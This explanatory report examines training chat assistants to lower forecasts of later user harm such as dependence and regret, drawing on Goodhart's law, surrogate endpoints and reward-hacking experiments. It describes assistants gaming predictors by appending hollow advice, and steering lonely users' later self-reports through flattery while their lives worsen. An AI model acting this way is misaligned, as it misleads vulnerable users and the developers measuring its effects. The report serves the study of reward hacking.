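# Assistants that game learned predictors of delayed harm during training

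## Training an assistant on forecasts of later harm

People bring personal troubles as well as work to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent surveys in which 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Some of the harm that may follow appears only later. A user may come to regret a conversation, wishing they had not taken part in it or acted on it. A user may also become dependent, meaning that their use continues or grows and either is hard for them to limit or displaces other parts of their life. Developers who want to train assistants to avoid these outcomes cannot wait weeks to learn how each conversation turned out, so they may instead train the assistant to lower a forecast of harm. The assistant can then learn any behavior that lowers the forecast, whether or not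 it leaves users better off.

For example, a man who lives alone might talk to an assistant every night. He describes his day, asks what to cook, and sometimes mentions that nobody has called him all week. The developer uses a second model to estimate from these conversations how lonely and dependent he will be in a month, and trains the assistant to lower that estimate. After some rounds of training, the assistant ends each reply with "maybe call a friend". The estimate falls, but the training doesn't check whether he calls anyone.

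No published study seems to have trained an assistant on a predictor of dependence and then followed its real users. The arguments for and against worrying rest on theory, related training experiments, trials with people, and records of assistants already in use.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

The policy is the assistant model being trained. Given the conversation so far, it assigns probabilities to possible replies and draws one. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise a number called the reward. The policy produces replies, each reply gets a reward, and an update makes high-reward replies slightly more probable and low-reward ones slightly less. Training repeats this cycle.

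People could supply the scores, but they are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a reward model to stand in for them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. The policy generates candidate replies, human evaluators compare them two at a time, and the reward model learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to input x, the model's probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

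σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The policy then trains against r with no person in the loop. Developers can refresh the reward model with new human comparisons as the policy changes, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, and they usually keep each update small so that the policy stays near the model that produced the replies.

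These comparisons record what someone liked on reading a reply, without any information about the following month. A harm predictor is meant to supply that information. It uses a conversation to estimate a later bad outcome for the user. The developer then reverses the estimate's sign and uses it as a reward, either alone or alongside the ordinary reward model.

### Why not train on the outcomes themselves?

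The obvious alternative is to ask users a month later and reward the policy for good answers. The first problem is that few people answer. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains its recommender partly on answers to a question about satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those prompts get a click. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, even though answering takes a single tap while the video is still playing. A loneliness questionnaire sent weeks later would presumably do no better unless the developer paid people to fill it in.

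The answers also come late. Reinforcement learning needs scores for new replies before each update, so with a four-week wait, a dozen updates would take most of a year.

The answers that do arrive are noisy. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* asked people the same wellbeing questions twice, about 27 days apart on average. Answers to single questions correlated at roughly 0.67 between the two times, and scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which combines several questions, at about 0.80. Under the study's simple model of measurement error, a correlation of 0.67 means that about a third of the variation between people's answers is error, though some of that third may be real change over the month.

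The worst problem for training is credit assignment: a delayed outcome does not show which reply caused it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes an agent that makes one wrong move at its third step, followed by dozens of correct ones. A single score at the end penalises all of these moves alike. Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Surveys Without Questions*, found the same problem in customer surveys, where a rating covers all of a customer's dealings with a firm and nobody can tie it to one of them. In the lonely man's case, the month includes thirty conversations with the assistant, as well as a cold, a birthday and a visit from his sister, any of which could have affected the outcome.

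### How to build a harm predictor

One approach is to train a classifier on what users later did or said. Given a conversation, including the reply under evaluation, it estimates the probability of some later event. The closest working example, described in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), is a classifier at Meta that predicts engagement rather than harm. It estimates the chance that a user will start a new session within six hours. With a different label, such as "said four weeks later that cutting down was hard", the same method would predict dependence. The Meta team describes the fitted relation as an association and "not a causal claim", and warns that accuracy on held-out data does not show that the score responds properly to a new assistant's behaviour. Consistent with this warning, the raw classifier score indicated an effect in the wrong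 direction in 31 of the team's 113 comparisons between a candidate assistant and a control. The full instrument, which adds a calibration step, made no such errors.

Meta used this classifier to choose between candidates, never as a reward. Other developers have included predictions of user behaviour in the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model trained partly on the output of models that make such predictions. Human preference remained the main part of that reward because the behavioural data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

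Classifiers trained to predict survey answers have so far been weak. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, linked 187,093 conversations from 766 people to a standard depression questionnaire. Their best model scored 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of people with and without at least moderate symptoms. About 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample. This task was easier than forecasting, because the questionnaire asked about the two weeks before the survey. Dependence may be even harder to predict. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), automatic classifiers found more emotional cues in the chats of people who had reported being lonelier before the study, but no similar pattern for emotional dependence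 or problematic use.

A developer with no outcome data can write a rubric and have a language model grade conversations against it. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to grade every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces) on seven signals, including whether the assistant takes over the user's decisions and whether it endorses itself as a substitute for human relationships. Over all 800 conversations, the two graders' rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.80, but the graders led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. Among conversations with the same assistant, the correlation averaged only 0.47. This lower correlation is more concerning for training, because training compares replies from a single policy.

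Much depends on what the rubric leaves out. The one in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of language models, says that gratitude, affectionate names for the assistant and very long working sessions do not by themselves count as dependency. Even a good grader, though, grades behaviour, and behaviour is some way from harm. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI had donated. They found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of them and observable harm in 10.5%. Language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours on their list satisfactorily, so the detection works tolerably well. But at most one in six of the conversations with such behaviour also showed harm. (A transcript can of course only show harm that comes up in the conversation.)

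The remaining approach simulates the follow-up with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The developer gives it a conversation and a description of a person, has it simulate the following days or weeks, and asks it to say, usually as a rating, whether that person regrets what happened. *RLHS* (2025) trains assistants on this kind of simulated hindsight. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a language model converts every exchange between a simulated student and a chatbot into changes in five quantities, including sociability and AI dependence, over 15 or 50 simulated days. The paper states that these quantities "do not measure effects on human users". *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulated users drift into unrealistic scenarios over long horizons and cannot reveal risks that are missing from the simulator's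 training data.

### The proposal to reward downstream outcomes

In *Position*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for training on later outcomes. They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that optimises for long-term wellbeing by rewarding downstream results such as reduced regret and sustained progress towards the user's goals. The paper reports no experiment.

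Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is harmless as a reply on one evening, but over several weeks it can postpone an honest look at the situation. Scoring each reply separately never penalises that delay. The researchers describe three kinds of training signal that could penalise it, each more expensive than the last.

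Per-turn behavioural markers are the easiest to score, because a grader can assess them one reply at a time. They are features of a reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate ambiguity, inviting them to take another person's perspective, and keeping emotional support separate from agreement. Anderson and colleagues caution that the markers still need validating against outcomes that matter, and until that happens they remain hypotheses about what helps.

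A value model predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from the part that has already happened, and the developer rewards each turn for the change in the prediction. Suppose the model puts the chance of a good outcome at 40% when the conversation opens, 55% after one reply and 50% after the next. The replies receive rewards of +0.15 and −0.05. If a follow-up later finds that things went well, the final reward is 1 − 0.50 = +0.50, and the total is 0.60, which is the real outcome minus the opening estimate. The estimates in between cancel out, which is why potential-based shaping, the technique behind this scheme, gives denser feedback while preserving the original objective under standard assumptions, as *TRACE* (2026) puts it. If the developer skips the follow-up, there is no final reward based on the real outcome. The total is then the last estimate minus the opening one, here +0.10, and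 the policy is rewarded for moving the estimate. Anderson and colleagues make the related point that shaping helps with credit assignment but somebody must still specify the long-term objective.

Comparing whole trajectories provides the training signal that takes the most effort to collect. The developer collects conversations along with how they ended for the user, and trains the policy to prefer those that ended in greater clarity or lower regret over those that ended with the user saying "I wish I'd seen it sooner". This method doesn't require working out which reply was responsible, but it does require gathering outcomes over time, the work that harm predictors are meant to avoid.

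Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-ups can be biased and sparse, and that collecting them at scale may encourage surveillance. They answer that the current alternative is training on engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a fair reply to the objection that measurement is too hard, but it is less helpful to a developer choosing among the three signals, because the easy ones to collect are easy because they don't measure outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose converting long-term measures into constraints or rewards, but they are blunter about the limits of the instruments. They say that models that estimate psychological scales from text can only be weak, context-specific approximations, and that a user who expresses no distress may still be in distress.

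### Real improvement and its imitations

If the developer trains the assistant on these forecasts and the predicted harm falls, at least three things may have happened to the man who talks to his assistant every night.

The user may be better off. The assistant noticed that he often mentions his sister and asked what stopped him from ringing her, so he rang. A month later, they have dinner on Thursdays, he talks to the assistant less, and he and his sister both say he is less lonely.

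Or the assistant has gamed the predictor, which means that it has lowered the predicted harm without lowering the harm that a follow-up would find. In the old conversations from which the predictor learned, advice to see friends often came up with users who did well afterwards, perhaps because those users had friends to see. The phrase is a surface cue, wording that the predictor associates with good outcomes but that does not itself produce them. So the assistant adds "maybe call a friend" to everything, including the reply about how long to boil an egg. The man stops noticing the line within a week. He still talks until two in the morning and is as lonely as before. (If the line did get him to the telephone, it would belong with the real improvements. The wording alone does not settle it.)

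The remaining possibility is that the assistant games the report by changing what users later say about an outcome without improving the outcome. Suppose the assistant tells the user every night how far he has come, and that an evening of good conversation is company no matter who provides it. By the time the questionnaire arrives, he has given up his choir and has not seen his sister since spring, but he still ticks "rarely lonely" and "no regrets".

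A survey a month later would reveal that the assistant had gamed the predictor, but not that it had gamed the man's own report. To detect that, a developer needs evidence that the assistant can't easily influence by talking to him, such as how many evenings he spent with other people. It also isn't always clear whether a report has been gamed. Loneliness is a feeling, so if he sincerely feels less lonely, something has improved, whatever happened to the choir. Dependence is easier to judge because its definition includes what using the assistant displaces.

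The policy can learn this behavior without intending anything or representing the predictor, the questionnaire or the man's interests. Some of its replies happen to contain the line about friends. Those replies score slightly better, so training makes them slightly more probable, and after enough updates the line appears throughout its replies. A training run can therefore produce an assistant that recites advice to lonely people even when its developers mean well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended result. It notes that formal accounts can explain the neglect of whatever goes unmeasured "without assuming a malicious agent".

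## Why an accurate forecast can fail as a training target

A harm predictor learns from conversations between one assistant and its users. Training then changes the assistant, so the link between wording and outcome in the old conversations may not hold in the new ones. Even a predictor that was perfectly accurate at the start can then make large errors, as the following invented example shows.

### A worked example

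Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 users and knows which of them later became dependent. The assistant suggested that 2,000 of them see friends, and 200 of those (10%) became dependent. Of the other 8,000 users, 1,600 (20%) became dependent. The overall rate was 18%. The harm predictor learns to estimate 10% for a conversation that contains the suggestion and 20% for one that doesn't. On new conversations with the same assistant, these estimates would be right on average.

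The predictor read only the latest conversation, which didn't show whether a user already had friends. The assistant had a memory of earlier conversations and made the suggestion mostly to users who had somebody to see.

| Users | Number | Later dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Friends, suggestion | 1,500 | 75 (5%) |
| Friends, no suggestion | 2,000 | 100 (5%) |
| No friends, suggestion | 500 | 125 (25%) |
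| No friends, no suggestion | 6,000 | 1,500 (25%) |

The suggestion has no effect. Users with friends have a 5% risk and users without friends have a 25% risk, whether or not they receive it. Those who received it did better only because three quarters of them had friends, compared with a quarter of the rest.

The developer now trains the assistant to lower predicted dependence, and it learns to make the suggestion to everyone. Predicted dependence falls from 18% to 10%. But there are still 3,500 users with friends and 6,500 without, so 1,800 of the 10,000 become dependent, which is 18% as before.

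Statisticians write the two quantities differently. P(dependent | suggestion) is the rate among users who happened to receive the suggestion, here 10%. P(dependent | do(suggestion)) is the rate if somebody makes sure every user receives it, here 18%. Training requires the second rate, but the predictor estimates the first, and a million more old conversations would only make that estimate of 10% more precise.

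Gaming can also be partial. Suppose the suggestion actually lowers each recipient's risk by one percentage point, and the recorded rates are still 10% with it and 20% without it. After training, the original 2,000 recipients stay at 10% and the other 8,000 go from 20% to 19%. Actual dependence falls from 18% to 17.2%, while predicted dependence falls to 10% as before. The actual drop is 0.8 points and the predicted drop is 8, so nine tenths of the predicted improvement is gaming. If a follow-up measured only whether dependence had fallen, this result would count as a success.

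The suggestion could also increase dependence. If lonely users take it as a brush-off and it raises their risk by one percentage point, the same records would still lead to the same predictor and the same training. Of the 6,000 users without friends who now receive the suggestion for the first time, 60 more would become dependent, and the actual rate of dependence would rise to 18.6%.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

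The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score. A developer who generates a hundred replies and keeps the one with the lowest predicted harm should expect a somewhat worse outcome than predicted. In this simple model, picking by the measure still improves the outcome, though by less than the scores indicate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in building AI agents, treats this form as the easiest to overcome, because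 anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it accordingly.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into conditions where the earlier relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Similarly, suggesting that a user see friends might help once a week but do nothing when the assistant ends every reply that way.

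In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by editing the gradebook, but the pupils learn nothing more. Manheim and Garrabrant call this subtype "metric manipulation".

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

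The worked example shows metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. Training changes the wording directly without changing the users' friendships. The predictor's rates are exact, so noise doesn't cause the failure. The suggestion doesn't help any user, so the failure doesn't depend on taking it to an extreme. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mechanism in ordinary reward models. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model can then learn to reward length, and training produces longer answers that are no better.

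"Causal" is the simpler label for this example, because the example works without a policy that has goals of its own. One could also class it as adversarial, with the policy as the cobra breeder, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe the cobra case as an agent manipulating a metric in response to an incentive. The classification matters for the remedy, because more data or a better-fitting model reduces noise but would leave the whole eight-point error in place here.

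### Telling gaming from improvement

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, called strategic classification, in which applicants, students or firms change their behaviour because a classifier is judging them. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) starts from the observation that some of these changes are gaming and some are self-improvement.

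Their classroom example has a student who can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the test and homework scores and chooses how much each counts towards the grade. Suppose an hour of studying adds 3 points to both scores, an hour of cheating adds 4 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 3 points to the grade, cheating 2 and copying 2.5, so the student studies. But if cheating and copying each added 7 points an hour, half an hour of each would raise both scores more than an hour of studying, and no weighting would make studying the student's best choice.

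Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that an evaluator can induce the desired effort exactly when the agent cannot do better on the observed features by shifting that effort into other actions. If some rule that rewards higher scores on those features can induce the effort, a simple weighted sum of them can too.

An assistant under training can similarly either find out what keeps the lonely man from ringing his sister or just add "maybe call a friend". The added line is the equivalent of cheating, since it lowers the predicted harm in any conversation, whatever the topic. The comparison is loose, because Kleinberg and Raghavan assume an agent that optimises perfectly within a fixed budget of effort, and neither assumption holds for training. More importantly, their teacher already knows which actions are studying and which are cheating, while the developer in the worked example doesn't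 know whether the suggestion helps.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show why that knowledge is hard to avoid. They define the improvement from a classifier as the average true outcome after people respond to it, minus the average before. A classifier incentivises improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. The first version of the worked example scores zero and counts as gaming. The version with a one-point benefit counts as improvement, although nine tenths of the predicted gain is false, so a developer who cares about the size of the benefit needs to know the difference itself as well as the label.

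Miller and colleagues use the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better engineers, or better engineers might contribute more. Both would produce the same correlation, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only in the first case.

The paper's main theorem makes this a general result. It concerns a procedure that is given data and how hard each feature is to change, and that always finds a classifier that incentivises improvement or reports failure if there is none. Such a procedure could show which of two linked variables, such as contributions and skill, causes the other. The test sets skill as the goal and makes contributions the only feature people can feasibly change. If contributions cause skill, the procedure finds a classifier. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions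 cannot raise skill, so the procedure reports failure. Running it once for each link recovers all the causal directions, which observational data cannot generally do. The procedure must therefore contain causal knowledge that the data alone do not supply.

The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect, which holds in many standard models but not all. It also does not show that good incentives are impossible. Miller and colleagues stress that developers are still free to investigate causes, for example through experiments. In the worked example, the developer could make the suggestion to a random half of users, wait, and find 18% dependence in both halves. But this experiment requires the weeks of waiting that the predictor was meant to avoid.

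A predictor that uses non-causal features can also sometimes be a good training target. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a classifier relies entirely on a non-causal feature and still produces improvement, because people find it easier to change the cause and the feature together than the feature alone. Similarly, a predictor of dependence might look for mentions of dinner with friends in the user's own messages. Those mentions don't reduce dependence, but the assistant may find it hard to elicit them unless the dinners take place. Whether the predictor works as a target depends largely on whether the assistant can get the user to talk about dinners that never happened.

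Later work has kept the main conclusion. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that learning to reward improvement requires assumptions about causal structure. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) finds that computing a suitable classifier can be difficult even with complete information, including the causal structure.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

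When the outcome that matters takes years to appear, a medical trial may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. A harm predictor's estimate is similarly a surrogate endpoint for later dependence.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in 1989. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes it as the first operational criterion of its kind. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, Prentice requires

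Y ⊥ T | S,

which means that among people with the same value of S, knowing which treatment they received tells you nothing more about Y. Here T is the old or the new assistant, S is predicted dependence and Y is actual dependence. Among users with a prediction of 10%, the old assistant's users became dependent 10% of the time and the new assistant's users 18% of the time. The predictor fails the test. The developer could not have discovered this from the original records, because they contained only one treatment.

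*Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) explains the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the surrogate meets Prentice's criterion or either of two later ones.

The paradox can arise when, for example, the surrogate is evenings out per week and the users are 80 sociable people and 20 isolated ones. Suppose a new assistant leads each sociable user to go out one more evening a week and each isolated user one fewer, so the average rises by 0.6. An extra evening out lowers dependence risk by ten points for isolated users and has no effect on the others' risk, so its average benefit is two points. The sociable users' extra evenings therefore raise the surrogate without lowering their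 risk, while each isolated user's risk rises by ten points, which raises the average risk by two.

The best-known medical example of this failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors treated frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack as a warning of sudden death and prescribed drugs to suppress them. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the trial tested whether this suppression improved survival. Patients had to have at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a review of one of the drugs. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed the patient's extra beats, so the surrogate had already responded to treatment in the patients they compared.

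The investigators stopped the two main arms, flecainide and encainide, in 1989 because too many treated patients were dying. According to the final figures in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the beats that doctors were counting but made fatal rhythm disturbances more likely. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes a follow-up trial of a third drug that also ended early, with more deaths in the treated group.

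CAST studied a particular group of patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the trial's result to other heart conditions without relevant data. That dispute is about who else should avoid the drugs and does not affect the result for the patients in the trial.

If lonely users feel brushed off, the worked example has the same structure as CAST, because the suggestion improves the surrogate but harms the user by another route. The developer is in one respect in a weaker position than the cardiologists, because their drugs at least changed something in the patient's heart, whereas the assistant can lower the predicted harm by changing only its own words.

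### What the formal results prove

It is easy to read too much into the several theorems about imperfect rewards in general. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a stand-in is unhackable only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically.

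The paper's cleaning robot example shows why randomness matters. Cleaning any of three rooms is truly worth 1 point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this reward never reverses the true ranking. If the robot can act at random, it can. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time earns only 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9, so the worse policy gets the higher reward. Language models choose their replies at random, so the theorem's result for random policies applies to them.

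The result still applies when training is restricted to policies near the original, because it holds for any set of policies that includes all the small variations around some policy. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable rewards always exist, although a developer would still have to find one.

However, the theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists. It doesn't show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or how much would be lost. Some of the pairs are harmless, because the stand-in only undervalues excellent behaviour that training would never have found. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend training a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

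Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens during training on a stand-in reward. They represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in the stand-in's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and doing so may lower the true reward.

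They tested this on 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments, rewards and settings. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell. The researchers generated the environments and rewards at random, so this figure isn't an estimate for chat assistants. It also excludes failures like the one in the worked example, where actual dependence stays at 18% throughout and the true reward never falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise reserves the term reward hacking for policies that end up worse than the one training started from. Neither standard would count an assistant that recites useless advice to everyone as a failure.

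Karwowski and colleagues also derive a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, training stops once further changes in behaviour bring too little extra stand-in reward. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed limit is too low, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall. Accuracy on old conversations doesn't help in setting the limit, because the predictor in the worked example was perfectly accurate on those.

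The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Developers measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the policy's replies, and train the policy to maximise

E[reward] − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose one reply in a million gets a score 1,000 points too high. A policy that produces such replies once in every thousand conversations raises its average reward by about one point, at a KL cost of less than 0.01. With heavier errors still available, the reward can rise without limit while the drift approaches zero and users gain nothing. *On Goodhart's law,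 with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a related conclusion without a penalty: if the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If the errors are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty enough makes true value arbitrarily high. They tested two open reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. However, they say independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

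Neither result fits a harm predictor well. The predictor outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot be enormous unless the developer converts that probability to an unbounded scale such as log-odds. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply either, because a user's risk of dependence cannot fall without limit.

The best policy under the penalty multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the example, the suggestion cuts predicted risk by 0.10, so with β = 0.1 its odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 for every user. It then reaches 35% of users instead of all of them. Predicted dependence falls to about 16.5%, but actual dependence stays at 18%, so the training still produces no benefit. The penalty only narrows the gap between the two figures from eight points to about 1.5.

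### Can limited optimisation still help?

People train on imperfect rewards all the time, often with good results. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that developers have usually avoided reward hacking with some care. In four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell. A harm predictor will probably also learn some real causes of harm. If asking about the sister lowers the man's risk by three points and the predictor estimates this correctly, training makes that question more common too. With the same penalty as before, the odds of the question rise by a factor of about 1.35, while the odds of the useless line rise by a factor of about 2.7. Some users would benefit, though by less than the predictor indicates.

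Stopping training early helps only if the benefit comes before the harm, as it would if an occasional suggestion helped and a constant one drove people away. Researchers have measured rises and falls of this kind in experiments with language models. In the other versions of the example, stopping early gains little or nothing. If the suggestion has no effect, dependence stays at 18% whenever training stops. If it helps each recipient by one point, stopping early forgoes part of the 0.8 points available. If it harms them, the damage begins with the first update. Predicted dependence falls to 10% in all these cases, so the developer cannot use it to decide when to stop.

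## Training experiments against learned scores

Deciding when to stop training requires a second measure that is closer to the true goal than the score the policy is trained to raise. Human ratings are the natural choice, but tracking them throughout training would require a great many. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study from OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of human raters. Later experiments have mostly used language models as judges, and one at Meta used live users. None of the experiments below trained a policy on a forecast of later harm, so they provide evidence about harm predictors only by analogy.

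### Gold and proxy scores

The OpenAI team treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them gold scores. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy models on the comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the gold score during training. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. This is over-optimisation, or training on a stand-in measure past the point where the true goal stops improving or gets worse.

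The team measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original. They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The original policy scores zero, α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly the gain wears off. The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n this is d = α/2β, half the distance at which the gain is entirely lost. For reinforcement learning it is d = e^(α/β − 1), about 37% of that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or roughly 1,400 candidate replies. The team chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement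 learning formula cannot hold at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, though the paper includes the caveat that this result might depend on the settings used. By the paper's calculation, which makes some simplifying assumptions, splitting the run into k equal stages and retraining the proxy on fresh labels for each one adds βd log k to the final gold score. For a harm predictor with a four-week follow-up, each new stage would add at least four weeks.

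The experiment does not reproduce the problem in the worked example. The gold model reads only the text that the proxy reads, so no hidden fact about the user, such as whether they have friends, can mislead the proxy. The OpenAI team attributed most of the fall to replies unlike those the proxy had learned from, which is extremal Goodhart. They also noted that the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

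Later researchers looked for the same curve in different setups. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, list attempted remedies that include ensembles of reward models, cleaner preference data and corrections for length. They had no gold score, so they tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's replies to the original policy's. When they trained four open models against an ordinary reward model, this win rate dropped late in training. Adding a KL penalty prevented the drop but also limited the gain, much as early stopping would.

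### Meta's predictor of heart reactions

The closest published experiment to training on a harm predictor used a predictor of user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant on predictions of how users would react, then gave those versions to real users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns.

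On 5,000 later conversations, the predictor scored 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. The team also used it to compare ten versions of the assistant, none of them trained to attract hearts, by averaging its scores for each version on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate that Meta saw in live tests. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score to block a release that would lower the heart rate, provided that it also checked helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

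They then used the predictor as a reward. Starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they trained three versions by repeatedly sampling four replies, picking the one with the highest reward and updating the model on it, with a KL penalty. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
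|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Actual hearts, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts and the aggressive version about 1,280. The team's 95% intervals for the increase are about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The team calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can supply many prompts and hearts. The real uncertainty is therefore wider, and the moderate version's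 result (p = 0.034) is not very secure.

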